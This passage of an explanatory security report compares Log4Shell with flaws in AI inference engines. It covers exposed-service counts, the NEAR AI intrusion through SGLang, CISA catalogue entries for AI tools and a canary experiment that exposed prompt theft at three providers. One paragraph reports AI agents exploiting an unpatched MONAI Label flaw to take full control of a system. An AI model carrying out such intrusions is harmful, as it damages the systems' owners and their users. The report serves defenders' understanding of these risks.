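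About 93% of the attempts were hostile, carrying commands to run or instructions to download more software. Most of the rest only tested whether a system was vulnerable. Attackers may have continued because they were still finding victims, but automated scanning takes so little effort that they might have continued even if they rarely succeeded.

Singh and colleagues found that activity in India in 2022 rose and fell partly in step with activity recorded by telescopes in the United States and Europe, with moderate correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. They made no such comparison for 2023 or 2025, so the data for the two highest peaks come from only one site.

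These figures don't show how many intrusions succeeded, since every attempt on the telescope was bound to fail. In early 2022, attackers elsewhere successfully used Log4Shell to install cryptocurrency miners and a version of Mirai, malware that floods websites with traffic. Singh and colleagues also cite a report in *Infosecurity Magazine* that about 125,000 servers were still potentially vulnerable in December 2023.

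### How many AI services are exposed?

Oligo Security reported finding thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. This is not a count of vulnerable engines, because many programs unrelated to AI also use ZeroMQ. A socket that does belong to an engine may carry JSON or msgpack instead of pickle, or the operator may have installed a fix. Checking each one would be hard, because the most direct test would be to attack it. The count also leaves out vulnerable sockets on private networks, which an intruder could reach from inside.

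The largest academic survey, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), counted 320,102 publicly reachable services across 15 kinds of software in April 2025. Nearly half (155,423) were copies of Ollama, while only 6,077 were vLLM and 4,234 were llama.cpp. The total also includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use to write and run code, and more than 100,000 chat pages and other user interfaces. The survey did not cover SGLang or TensorRT-LLM.

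Even the count of 6,077 vLLM services is a poor measure of the danger from ShadowMQ. It covers services that people can use over the web, which any company selling access to a model must have. An open API doesn't mean that the internal messaging port is also open, and the count doesn't show which version of vLLM or which features each service uses. The count is more useful for flaws that an attacker could reach through the API, like the one in video handling, but it still leaves out servers behind another company's gateway, even though the gateway might pass a malicious request on to them.

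The 125,000 servers in the *Infosecurity Magazine* report are about twelve times the number of vLLM and llama.cpp services in the survey, whether those services are vulnerable or not. The figures come from different years and methods, but they suggest that Log4Shell still had far more targets than the vLLM and llama.cpp flaws two years after it was fixed.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a more recent count by Mysterium VPN, whose researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the addresses at which programs accept requests. Only 2% of them, or about 735, required credentials through HTTP authentication. Mysterium sells a service for protecting internet connections, so it has a commercial interest in making unprotected ones look dangerous.

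The missing gates don't prove that anyone could use the other 98%, because a program can accept a request and then check for a key itself. The total is much lower than in the 2025 survey, but the two teams may well have counted different kinds of service, so the difference isn't evidence that exposure has fallen.

### The intrusion at NEAR AI

On 8 November 2026 an attacker exploited a remote code execution flaw in SGLang on one inference server at NEAR AI, a company that runs models for other businesses and promises to keep their requests private. From that server the attacker got into the company's other systems. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes what the attacker reached.

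The attacker downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, along with plan and balance information for some accounts, from an internal system behind Private Chat, a product that NEAR AI had already deprecated. The attacker also took chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system. Logs exposed two customers' API keys, which let a program use NEAR AI's cloud service. The company found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

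The attacker could also have read requests as the server processed them that day, including those sent in confidential mode. That mode uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware designed to hide data even from the company that runs the machine. SGLang ran inside this environment because it has to read requests to answer them, so an attacker who controlled SGLang could read them too. The 18 agents ran outside the environment.

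NEAR AI revoked all active sessions and the exposed keys, replaced its other credentials, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix for SGLang on all its inference servers. It also reported the flaw to the SGLang project and contacted the users whose data it knew the attacker had taken.

The number of people whose requests the attacker could have seen is unknown. The browser maker Brave uses NEAR AI for some chats with its Leo assistant, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). NEAR AI has not said whether the affected server handled any of those chats. If it did, some of those affected may never have heard of SGLang or NEAR AI, much as many Log4Shell victims had never heard of Log4j.

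No one has publicly tied the intrusion to a CVE, and by 10 November NEAR AI had not named the affected versions or said whether SGLang's developers had released a fix. An obvious candidate is CVE-2026-111391, the code execution flaw that OffSeq recorded 23 days before the attack. However, NEAR AI reported the flaw it found to the SGLang project, which may mean that the company thought it was new, and that would count against this candidate. It is unclear whether the flaw involved pickle or an internal port, so this was not necessarily a ShadowMQ attack.

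SGLang's other users know that an attacker has exploited a flaw in the engine, but they have too little information to check whether their version has it, so they can't do much about it. During the Log4j emergency, users had a CVE number and a list of affected versions almost from the start.

### Attacks on the software around the engines

CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities only when it has evidence of real attacks (Lee, 2026, *Weekly Security Brief*). In late November 2026, 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*, an unofficial copy of the catalogue with a few additions, listed 1,809 flaws. The vendors it named included the makers of several AI tools, but not vLLM, SGLang, Ollama or llama.cpp.

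| Software | What it does | Added to CISA's catalogue in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Lets people assemble AI applications from ready-made parts | August |
| MLflow | Manages machine-learning experiments | August |
| LiteLLM | Passes requests to models from many providers | 2 September |
| Starlette | Handles web requests for Python programs | 2 September |
| GPUStack | Runs models on several GPU machines | 9 November |
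| MONAI Label | Helps people label medical images | November |

ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that CISA added a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, and Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2026) reports the same for MLflow. An attacker could exploit either flaw without an account.

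GPUStack is the closest of the six to an inference engine. It serves models through vLLM or SGLang, and the flaw let an attacker become its administrator without logging in. *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an administrator can create lasting API keys, read the credentials of connected cloud services and run code. Such an attacker doesn't need a flaw in the engine. The maintainers published their advisory on 31 July, more than three months before CISA reported attacks, and version 2.2.0 fixes the flaw. Anyone who installed it promptly would have been protected from this flaw by November.

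Starlette is the most like Log4j. It is a general web framework beneath both vLLM and LiteLLM, as Callahan (2026) explains in *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure*, and many people who run those programs have probably never heard of it. Its KEV entry shows that attackers have exploited Starlette, but much other software also uses it, so the entry doesn't show that anyone has broken into a vLLM server this way.

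Attackers have broken into some of these tools. In August, Microsoft documented compromises at real organisations involving LiteLLM, Kestra (a workflow tool) and RAGFlow (which connects models to documents). The attackers stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The next day, the security company Wiz reported 90 days of attacks on its honeypots, which are decoy systems for observing attackers, so its data shows what attackers attempt but doesn't establish that they compromised real organisations.

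Attackers may still be targeting the main engines, even though the catalogue doesn't list them. CISA identifies each entry by a CVE number, so the flaw used against NEAR AI can't have its own entry until it has a number. The engines' absence does suggest that attackers have found the surrounding tools easier to exploit, or that defenders have found attacks on those tools easier to recognise. Many of these tools have a web interface that operators deliberately put on the internet, while an engine's internal ports are usually harder to reach.

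That advantage could shrink as attacks become easier. In November 2026, AI agents exploited a flaw with no available fix in MONAI Label, a medical labelling tool, and gained full control of a system, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). The tool has far fewer users than Log4j, and a human attacker might not have thought it worth attacking. If agents can easily find and exploit flaws in obscure software, developers can rely less on a feature being rare.

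### Fewer servers, but more to steal

Many of the systems that Log4Shell affected held little of value except computing power. An inference server has expensive GPUs, which an intruder could use to mine cryptocurrency or run models for free. It may also hold a private model, and one of the SGLang flaws from July 2026 would let an attacker copy its weights. The requests it handles can be worth even more, since people paste contracts, source code and passwords into chatbots and coding assistants.

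Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique links and credentials, then watched for anyone using them. They found that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers, in one case since mid-July. Some attackers tried stolen cloud keys within hours, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

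Nobody has identified an engine flaw as the entry point in any of the three breaches. In the largest, the stolen data included requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran, so the copying probably took place where traffic first arrived rather than in the engine. The experiment is evidence of how much attackers value inference traffic, but not of how often they exploit engines.

One provider also serves many products. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, report that a breach at Fireworks, which runs models for other companies, affected Cursor, Notion and Uber, but they don't give the cause. With Log4Shell, an attacker who wanted to reach three companies usually had to find a vulnerable system at each one. An attacker inside a shared provider may get data from all three at once, even if only one server has the flaw. But a single provider can also fix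 all its servers in a day, as NEAR AI did, which protects every customer.

On the public record, Log4Shell was easier to exploit and had many more targets than any known flaw in an inference engine. NEAR AI is the clearest confirmed case of an attacker getting in through an engine, while attempts on Log4j have come from thousands of addresses over several years. A few intrusions through engines could still do a lot of damage at large providers, and some may have gone unnoticed. None of the three providers in Dragos's experiment knew about the thefts until the researchers told them.
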